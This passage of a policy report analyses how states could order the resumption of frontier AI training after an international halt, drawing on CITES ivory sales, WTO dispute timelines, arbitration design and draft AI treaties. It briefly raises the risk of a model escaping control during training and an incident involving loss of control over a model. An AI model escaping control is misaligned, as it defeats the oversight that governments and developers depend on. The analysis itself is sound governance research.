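Under the compromise, the conference set the conditions, many of them based on faults that the panel of experts had found. The CITES Secretariat checked whether each state had met them, and the Standing Committee, a smaller group of governments, had to agree that it had. CITES's *Decision 10.1 Part A* (1999) contains the conditions and the Secretariat's findings.

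Secretariat staff visited the three sellers and Japan in November 1998. Botswana had destroyed its older paper records after copying them to a computer, and had then lost possibly several thousand database entries. Nobody could confirm where the older tusks had come from. Botswana wrote in December that it had worked on the remaining problems, but the Secretariat could not verify this before the committee met.

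In February 1999 the committee authorised Namibia to sell 13.8 tonnes and Zimbabwe 20 tonnes, while Botswana had to wait (Hansard, 1999). The Secretariat inspected Botswana again in March and found that it had met the outstanding condition, so it could sell its 20 tonnes (CITES, 1999). The failed inspection had delayed Botswana by only a few weeks. States would find a narrow failure much easier to accept if an AI inspectorate could repeat a test this quickly.

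Later applicants had a harder time:

| Year | Decision on ivory |
|---|---|
| 2000 | South Africa's elephants move to Appendix II, but it may not sell ivory |
| 2002 | Botswana, Namibia and South Africa win conditional approval for a sale; Zimbabwe and Zambia do not |
| 2007 | Zimbabwe joins the planned sale, and the four sellers accept a nine-year break from new requests after it |
| 2008 | The four states sell about 100 tonnes to China and Japan |
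| 2010 | Tanzania and Zambia ask to sell their stocks, and the conference refuses |

According to Polity's *SADC Neighbours Support a Southern African Position at the 11th CITES Conference* (2000), South Africa asked for an experimental ivory quota soon after the first three states sold theirs. It had to wait until 2008 to sell. Tanzania and Zambia were never allowed to, although more states voted for their requests in 2010 than against them. According to Stellenbosch University, Zimbabwe tried in 2022 to reopen the trade for itself and the other three sellers, but the restrictions remained.

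By 2010, opponents could argue that the 2008 sale had encouraged poaching. Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar made the best-known statistical case for this in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (2016). They looked at dead elephants found by rangers and, from the share killed by poachers, estimated that poaching rose by about 66 percent when CITES announced the sale. They found no similar jump in natural deaths or in the other possible causes they examined. The statisticians Fiona Underwood and Robert Burn disputed the result, partly because of how the study combined data from different sites. Growing demand in China could also have raised poaching at about the same time.

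The evidence is hard to interpret because the sale affected the ivory market everywhere at once, which left no unaffected group of elephants for comparison. An AI model released worldwide would create the same problem. States that want to learn from the first run should therefore agree beforehand what they will measure and how they will analyse it. The 1997 decision provided for a halt to trade if poaching escalated "owing to the resumption of legal trade", so applying it requires deciding whether legal trade caused the increase, which researchers still dispute. A rule that stops training after a defined event, whatever its cause, would be easier to apply.

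Latecomers in such a system are also affected by what earlier states did. Tanzania and Zambia had taken no part in the 2008 sale. If each place in an AI order required a vote, the last state could lose its turn because of an accident in the first, even if the last state's own laboratories were safe. Denying it a turn may be justified if the accident reveals a danger common to all large runs, but not if it shows only that the first state was careless.

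If each party to an AI agreement had an equal vote, the EU could set the order against the wishes of the United States and China together. Finke assumes 33 parties, of which 23 are EU members, and a two-thirds majority would take 22 votes. If the EU voted as one party, there would be 11 votes, and any eight of the others could still outvote both powers. Neither power would sign such a treaty without some protection, most obviously a veto. A vote of all parties might then let smaller states block an order but give them little power to shape one.

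The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a less drastic voting rule. If its parties cannot reach consensus on changing their limits, two thirds of those voting can change them, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other countries. An AI agreement could require separate majorities among states with many chips and states with few. But if only two or three states had many chips, each of them would again have something close to a veto.

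### A fixed schedule

The parties could also write the order into the treaty, as the Washington Naval Treaty did with its replacement tables. Nobody would then have to trust a council or a secretariat to choose fairly later. Each state would know its place before it signed, and its parliament could reject the treaty if that place was too far down the list.

The negotiators would have to fix the order years before anyone knew which states were ready. They could reduce this problem by setting tiers and dates but letting a state start only if it has passed the gate. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments will accept different dates for different groups, since it gave developing countries that used few ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply with its original limits. But the later date helped those countries, whereas a later date for resuming AI training would put a state at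 a disadvantage.

### Each state for itself

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Each then decided for itself when to let it fly again, without any common order. The United States cleared it in November 2020 and Brazil a week later. Canada and the EU followed in January 2021, Australia in February and India in August. China approved the design changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

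Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, other countries had largely relied on American certification of the company's aircraft. The American regulator had missed the danger in the flight-control software, so several other regulators carried out their own reviews. Canada added a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning. Separate decisions can therefore uncover problems that a single body would miss, and a mistake by one regulator does not bind the others.

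The comparison fails on the most important point, which is who bears the risk. When Brazil cleared the 737 MAX early, most of the risk fell on people who flew in Brazil. A Canadian who distrusted the decision could avoid those flights, and Canada could keep the aircraft out of its airspace. If Brazil cleared a dangerous training run, Canadians would share the risk from the start. Canada also lost little by waiting two months, whereas a state that waits while its rival trains may lose a lead. Each government would then feel pressure to clear its own laboratories as soon as another did.

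States could still use the aviation approach once a model has been trained. A government could refuse to let a foreign model into its market until its own experts had tested it. This would reduce the income from an early place in the order and give the first developer a reason to satisfy other countries' testers. It would not stop a model from escaping control during training or an army from using one at home.

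### Judging facts and choosing weights

Disagreements about the order can be about facts or about how much each fact should count. Inspectors can establish, at least approximately, whether China has accounted for its chips, but they can't determine by inspection how much that should count compared with a clean safety record.

Finke gives two reasons why a government might weigh risks differently from an expert council and reject its verdict. The government might be more or less worried about mass unemployment relative to rogue AI than the experts are, or it might be more or less cautious overall. Finke thinks governments would see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to sign an agreement that included one. An alternative in the paper is to ask the experts narrower questions, such as whether anyone has solved a listed technical problem.

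Governments should choose the criteria, the threshold for resuming and any weights, because they answer to their citizens for the result. A secretariat should judge whether each state has met the threshold. It should not help choose the weights, and governments should not be able to edit its findings. CITES came fairly close to this arrangement in 1997, although the Standing Committee still had to endorse the Secretariat's findings.

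The line between the two tasks is less clear in practice. The 1997 decision required the sellers to cooperate in law enforcement "through such mechanisms as the Lusaka Agreement", an African treaty against wildlife crime. According to CITES, Namibia and Zimbabwe were unlikely to join that treaty and Botswana was still considering it. The Secretariat accepted other forms of cooperation from all three. It also approved Japan, whose new rules for ivory dealers would only take effect the following March, but refused to count regulations that Botswana had only drafted. Both judgements seem reasonable, since Japan's rules had a fixed starting date and Botswana's did not. Still, the Secretariat was deciding how strict the conditions were as well as whether states met them. Vaguer tests in an AI treaty will likewise give its inspectors more influence over the order in which states resume training.

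### Bodies that already exist

No existing body could set the order today, but several could do part of the work.

| Body | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Independent summaries of the evidence | Inspectors, and a mandate to recommend anything |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Long experience of judging states one at a time | A mandate for AI, and staff who know chips |
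| Network of AI safety institutes | People who can test frontier models | China's membership, and authority over governments |
| UN Security Council | Decisions that bind all UN members | Technical staff, and a way around five vetoes |
| US–China dialogue on AI | The two governments whose consent matters most | Any agreed limit, a secretariat, and all other states |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and review existing research in an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel could help governments judge whether the world is ready to lift a halt. To help decide the order in which states resume, it would have to compare individual countries, which would probably make appointments to the panel far more political.

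The Security Council resembles a two-power council, except that three other states also hold vetoes. Russia is one of them, and Finke does not assume that it would sign a halt. If it did not, it could still veto the order in which the signatories resume training.

Belfield argues for building an International AI Agency out of the network of safety institutes. The institutes would first test frontier models, then agree on safeguards through the AI summits, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. His 2024 list of members includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU but not China. Beijing might therefore see an agency that grew out of this network as an American alliance, and would then have little reason to accept its judgement on which states were ready to resume training. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, so if a halt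 lasted only five years, the parties would have to start building the agency on the first day.

### When the talks fail

Every arrangement has a default, which is what happens if governments don't agree on an order. The default affects the result even when talks succeed, because no government will accept an order that leaves it worse off than the default would.

Suppose states A and B would together gain 10 points from an agreed resumption, which they can divide through places in the order, allowances and payments. By default, both resume without an agreement, and A does better than B because it has more chips. Suppose an agreement gives each state what it would have had by default, plus half of whatever the agreement adds. Real negotiators may not split the gain equally, but the example shows the direction in which the default shifts the division.

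| Default | A's points if talks fail | B's points if talks fail | A's points in a deal | B's points in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody resumes | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Everybody resumes | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| A fallback order with B first | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

B can more than double its share by securing a favorable default, even if the parties never use that default. Governments would notice this, so negotiating the default could become as difficult as negotiating the order itself.

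If the halt continues when talks fail, the state that minds it least has the stronger bargaining position. That might be the leader in AI, which keeps its better models during the halt, or a government that takes the dangers of AI especially seriously. If every state resumes when talks fail, the state with the most computing power has less need for an agreement.

The two AI proposals have opposite defaults. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, so the halt continues if its Council deadlocks. A party may leave on 12 months' notice, but it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that year. Probably no one could enforce this against the United States or China, but the draft at least doesn't reward a party for blocking an agreement. Finke's halt ends unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension. The United States has by far the most AI computing power, so it would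 have the most to gain from stalling until the halt expired.

Even a default that is bad for everyone may not force an agreement. In 2011, the US Congress told a bipartisan committee to find $1.2 trillion in savings and set automatic spending cuts as the penalty for failure. Both parties disliked the cuts, but the committee still failed, and the cuts began in March 2013. Using an uncontrolled return to frontier training as the penalty would be much riskier.

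A fallback order is safer, provided that neither rival strongly prefers it to a negotiated one. For example, if talks failed, the halt could continue for another year, and then every state that had passed the gate could resume in tiers, with the United States and China starting on the same date with equal allowances. Neither could then gain a head start by stalling. Smaller states would also know the date by which they could start, whatever the two powers did. The treaty would have to state the fallback in full before anyone signed, including the limits on each run, because the same vetoes could block a fallback that still needed the Council's approval.

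## Disputes over placement and changes after the order has begun

Governments will still argue about their places in the order after they have agreed on the rules and who applies them. Suppose inspectors find that state B has 1,500 chips missing, when the gate allows 1,000. B might say the inspectors miscounted. It might accept the figure but argue that 600 of the chips burned in a warehouse fire and should be excluded. Or it might say that a limit of 1,000 is unfair to a country with as many chips as B.

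Inspectors should settle the argument about the count, because they can count again. A different team should do the recount, since the original one has its reputation to defend. Whether burned chips count as missing is a question of how to apply the rule, and expertise in data centres helps little with that, so it suits an arbitrator, a neutral outsider whose decision binds both sides. Disputes over the limit itself should go to all the parties, who can renegotiate it. A new limit should only affect places in the order at least one full gap away, or a state about to resume could fail a test it had passed the week before.

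A government that expects to lose a dispute over the facts has a reason to challenge the rule instead, because renegotiation takes longer. Whoever receives an objection should therefore decide within a day or two whether it concerns the facts or the rule, and the existing rule should apply until the parties change it.

### Article XI of the MIRI draft

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a party with a concern about another party's compliance notifies that party, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The other party must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the concern remains, the complaining party can ask the Council to help adjudicate and can request a challenge inspection. The Council can have the Technical Body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose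 extra monitoring or restrictions, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

Scher and colleagues modelled the article on the Chemical Weapons Convention but cut the deadline for explanations from ten days to five, which they think may still be too long. In five days, a state with 10,000 H100s could perform about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the original cap. They hope rulings will come fast enough for parties to wait for them before taking Protective Actions.

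However, Article XI sets no deadline for the ruling itself. It is written for disputes in which one party accuses another. A state that thinks inspectors have placed it too late in the order has nobody to accuse, and none of the Council's listed remedies would move it forward. The article also leaves open whether an accused state may continue training while the Council deliberates. If the dispute is between the United States and China, those two states are also the only judges, and each has a veto.

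Parties also have unequal access to evidence. The Technical Body must pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other parties have no such right, so Brazil, for example, might have to contest its place in the order without seeing inspection reports that both countries had read.

### How long trade disputes take

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows what can happen to deadlines. Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste (2020), in *Informing WTO Reform*, counted 623 disputes between pairs of members from 1995 to July 2020, while the International Court of Justice had dealt with only 178 since 1947.

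A WTO complaint begins with consultations. If these fail, a panel of three people chosen for that case establishes the facts and rules on them. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which was designed as a standing court of seven. A government that loses gets time to comply, and another panel decides any dispute about whether it has.

| Stage | Time set by the rules | Average to mid-2020 |
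|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 2 months | 5.4 months |
| Panel | 9 months at most | 17.1 months |
| Appeal | 2 to 3 months | 4.3 months |
| Time to comply, where an arbitrator sets it | 15 months as a guideline | 11.5 months |
| Panel on whether the loser has complied | 3 months | 13.2 months |

At these averages, a case that went through consultations, a panel and an appeal would take about 27 months to reach a final ruling, almost twice the 14 months that the rules allow. The system also slowed down over time. The first ten panels took between 226 and 455 days, but ten panels that had recently reported as of 2019 took between 365 and 1,117, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, which blames the slowdown partly on longer lists of claims and a more legalistic culture. A brochure for the WTO's 20th anniversary called the system one of the fastest in the world. That may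 well be true, so hopes of resolving disputes about AI training in weeks look optimistic.

In WTO disputes, delay favours the government that broke the rules, because panels do not award compensation for past losses. The Cato Institute describes this as a "free pass" of three years or more. Ecuador objected to the EU's rules on banana imports, which changed only in 2011, after more than 20 years. Hoekman and colleagues note that Ecuador never received compensation for the trade it had lost. A state that lost a head start in AI would be in a similar position, because no ruling could restore the months in which its rival trained alone.

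Since December 2019, a losing government has been able to escape a ruling even more simply, by appealing to a WTO Appellate Body that can no longer hear cases. The United States blocked new appointments to the body as its members' terms expired. With nobody to decide the appeal, the panel's ruling does not take effect. The WTO's head of legal affairs counted 25 such "appeals into the void", four of them in the past year (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new members for the hundredth time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026).

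Some WTO members have built a substitute in which arbitrators hear the appeals. It had 61 members by March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. But it works only when both governments in a dispute have joined. WTO members also still use the main system. In two years they brought 22 new disputes, adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and settled eight disputes themselves. Many governments evidently still want a ruling or a settlement, even though a loser can avoid complying.

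### Rulings and the length of the gap

If a ruling on one state's place takes longer than the gap between starts, the next state will start before the ruling arrives. With a three-month gap, five more places would open during an average WTO panel case, and eight before a final ruling on appeal. With a 12-month gap, one would open during the panel case and two before the final ruling. The quickest of the first ten panels took 226 days, which is longer than the three-month gap but shorter than the 12-month one.

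A ruling within the gap can also come too late if the state whose placement is disputed is allowed to train in the meantime. With 10,000 H100s, it can finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 12 days. The parties therefore need a fast procedure and a rule for what happens while it is under way.

No AI proposal contains a procedure for settling disputes over placement. The one below is inferred from trade and tax disputes, and the exact number of days for each step matters less than the total.

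| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspectorate announces that a state may take up its place, and opens the data behind its decision |
| 14 | Objections close |
| 35 | A second team of inspectors reports on the disputed facts |
| 42 | Each side submits a final proposal |
| 56 | The arbitrator picks one of the two proposals |

All parties should be able to see the data, but chip owners will worry about their secrets. A reading room at the inspectorate, where approved experts could study the files without copying them, would probably be an acceptable compromise. If a state objects to its place in the order, the inspectorate should defend the decision, so that there is always an opposing side. Other states should be able to comment, as third parties can at the WTO, because moving one state may affect their places too.

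An eight-week dispute process would fit into a three-month gap of 91 days. But if inspectors first needed six weeks to clear the previous state's run, the total would be 98 days, and the next state's date would be missed by a week. A 12-month gap would leave nearly nine months to spare. A three-month gap is therefore realistic only if the parties settle most disputes before the first state resumes, so that later disputes concern only new events.

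### Final-offer arbitration

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one of them, whereas in ordinary arbitration the arbitrator can impose any settlement. American baseball uses the final-offer form for salary disputes, according to IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution*.

Suppose the second team of inspectors confirms that state B reported an incident 40 days late, and the parties now dispute only how long B should wait as a result. B offers one month, its rival A demands 12, and the arbitrator privately thinks four would be fair. An ordinary arbitrator who splits the difference would impose 6.5 months, and A could raise this to 12.5 by demanding 24. A final-offer arbitrator, who must pick one of the two proposals, would choose B's one month because it is closer to four than 12 is. A would have won by asking for six months,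 which is closer to four than B's offer is.

Arbitrators tend to split the difference. Hoekman and colleagues describe this pattern in how WTO arbitrators decide how long a government has to comply. Complainants ask for very short periods, losing governments ask for long ones, and the arbitrator usually settles on something in between. If both sides expect a compromise, neither wants to make concessions beforehand. Economists call this the chilling effect, and the economist Kritikos traces the argument to work by Stevens in 1966.

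Experiments do not support the prediction that final-offer arbitration leads to more settlements. Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) had people bargain under final-offer and ordinary arbitration, with the same uncertainty about what the arbitrator would consider fair. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes. An earlier version of the paper, *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990), reports no evidence that final-offer arbitration eliminates the chilling effect. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) also describes a line of experiments with fewer disputes under ordinary arbitration. In most of these, both sides had the same information, which would rarely be true of a state and its rival arguing about a data centre.

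The better argument for final offers is speed. The arbitrator does not have to design a solution, and both sides know the two possible outcomes two weeks in advance. States have accepted the method for tax disputes, where an international convention on tax treaties makes "last best offer" arbitration the default if both countries have agreed to arbitrate, according to the National Law Review. UN DESA (2020), the UN's department for economic and social affairs, argues in a draft tax handbook that the mere availability of arbitration encourages tax authorities to settle first.

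An arbitrator who must choose between two proposals should decide only what follows from the facts, such as the length of a delay. If the choice were between two counts of missing chips, the arbitrator might have to accept a false one, because both could be wrong. Both proposals could also be dangerous, so neither should let a state resume training before it has passed the tests.

The choice of arbitrator may affect the result. The WTO's director-general has appointed the panel about 70 percent of the time, usually because the two sides could not agree on its members. Complainants won 65 percent of their claims when the director-general appointed the panel and 52 percent when both sides agreed on it. Hoekman and colleagues do not know why. For AI, the parties could approve a list of arbitrators before the first state resumes and draw one by lot for each case. Arbitrators should stay in office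 until they are replaced, so that no government can empty the list by blocking appointments. The ruling should be final, since an appeal would use up the rest of a short gap between one state's restart and the next.

### Who waits during a dispute

Suppose state A is due to resume training 91 days before state B, and B objects to A's place in the order. The parties could make only A wait, make every state wait, or let the order go ahead unchanged.

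If only A waits while B's objection is heard, B gains from objecting even if it is wrong, because an eight-week dispute would shrink A's head start from 91 days to 35. B's date should therefore move back by 56 days if its objection fails, which would restore the original gap and remove the incentive. B would also have more to lose by objecting, and Farber and colleagues found that disputes were less frequent when they were more costly. But B could ask a friendly state near the end of the queue to object on its behalf. The parties cannot fully prevent this, but they can hear all objections to the same place in the queue together, so that four objectors cause one eight-week delay instead of four.

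If everyone waits while a dispute is resolved, a single state can hold up the whole order. With 11 parties and an objection to each of the ten later places, the delays would add up to 560 days, or about a year and a half. A government that wanted the halt to continue might object just to cause this delay. The first state would also benefit, because even if it had to stop training, it could keep using its new model while the others argued.

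If the order stays in effect while a state's place in it is disputed, that state can finish its training run before the arbitrator rules. A state with a weak case would then do best to start training immediately and draw out the arbitration.

When others dispute a state's place, the least bad default is probably to make only that state wait. The states behind it should keep their dates unless they raised an objection that fails. When a state objects to its own late place, no other state should have to wait. If it wins, it should start as soon as the arbitrator has ruled, provided it has passed the gate.

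### After the first state has resumed

An event gives the remaining states a reason to stop if it reveals a problem they might share. Otherwise, it concerns only the state that caused it.

| Event | Effect on that state | Effect on the rest of the order |
|---|---|---|
| It openly starts a few days early | Its next run moves back by several times the days it gained | None |
| It trains secretly above the cap | It loses its place until it passes the gate again | Stops until inspectors know how they missed the run |
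| It misses its turn | It may postpone the turn once, with notice | None |
| It has a serious incident | It stops training | Short pause, then depends on the cause |
| It withdraws | It gives up its place | Depends on how much it could train |

If one state started early, the states after it in the order would be tempted to do the same, so the penalty has to be large. It also has to be automatic, because negotiating one would take longer than the training run. Inspectors cannot prove that a state has deleted every copy of a model, so the penalty should be set as if the state still had one. Under the MIRI draft, other parties might respond to a secret run with Protective Actions if they had credible evidence that it was aimed at superintelligence. They would be less likely to act on a mistaken suspicion if inspectors could quickly measure what the state had done.

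A missed turn is less dangerous. A state short of chips or money should be able to postpone its turn without losing it, as navies could under the London treaty. If another state caused the delay by failing to deliver promised chips, that state should stop training until it delivers them. Myanmar's missed turns as ASEAN chair suggest that the return date should be set when the turn is postponed.

After a serious incident, nobody will know at first whether other developers have the same fault. All states, including those already training, should therefore stop large runs for a fixed period, such as 30 days, while inspectors look for the cause. If the fault is specific to one laboratory, the others can resume, with every date in the order moved back by the same 30 days. If the fault lies in a common training method, or if inspectors cannot find it, the order should stay suspended until inspectors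 know how to prevent a repetition. An indefinite suspension needs some check, so the agreement could require the inspectorate to publish its evidence every 30 days and let the parties challenge it.

An automatic pause can also be abused. Finke warns that someone who wants to keep an AI halt in place could deliberately cause incidents. A state that had just finished its own run might do the same to hold back its rivals. Finding the culprit could be hard, since it is often unclear whether the AI system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer is to blame. Finke cites a database that attributes 211 of 370 AI incidents in 2025 to malicious actors. The pause should therefore take effect only after severe harm or a loss of control over a model, and a state that staged an incident should lose its place in the order.

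### Is four months' notice too short?

Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawal so that signatories can leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. Finke matches the notice period to the fastest build so far, not to the 12 months planned for a gigawatt-scale site. Finke is being cautious about how quickly an outsider could build, and also assumes that the signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's expansion.

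This notice period would be fairly short by international standards, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements.

The reasoning does not account for an order of resumption, because Finke expects the cap to rise for every state at once. If states resume in order, a state that has to wait *w* months can start *w* − 4 months sooner by immediately giving four months' notice to leave. In the two-tier example with a three-month gap, no state would gain by leaving. With four tiers at six-month intervals, the last states would wait 18 months and would save 14. If 11 states resumed one at a time, the last would wait five years and would save four years and eight months. A state could also build its data centre during the notice period and have it ready on the day it left.

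Other states could cut off chip supplies to a state that leaves or refuse to buy its AI services, and many governments would care about their reputation. But Finke assumes a great power would face few material penalties and would comply mainly to protect its reputation. A four-month withdrawal period is short enough that such a state might leave rather than wait several years for its turn. The 12-month period in the MIRI draft would reduce the temptation, but a state in the last of four tiers could still resume training six months sooner by leaving.

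The draft relies more on requiring a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the state remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to permanently shut them down, or place important AI infrastructure in third countries that could seize it. These measures would deter withdrawal much better than a longer notice period, but a government would have to trust its rival not to use a switch without cause.

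The agreement could also omit the withdrawal clause, as Finke would prefer if no capable state remained outside it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A party could still claim that circumstances had changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks a new outside competitor might justify that claim. With or without the clause, a government determined to leave would probably find a legal argument for doing so.

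A better agreement would treat the danger Finke describes separately from impatience with the queue. If inspectors or intelligence agencies found an outsider building a frontier data centre, the parties could raise the cap together within four months, without anyone leaving. A state that wanted to leave for any other reason would have to give at least 12 months' notice. A state late in the queue could still exaggerate an outside threat, but it would have to convince the other parties, and raising the cap for everyone would not give it a head start.

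If a state with few chips withdraws, the order can continue without it, but if the United States or China withdrew, the other states probably wouldn't keep waiting their turn. The treaty could let every remaining state that had passed the gate start training on the day the withdrawal notice period ended, with the same limits on each run. The departing power would then gain much less by leaving, though its departure would still end the order for everyone.
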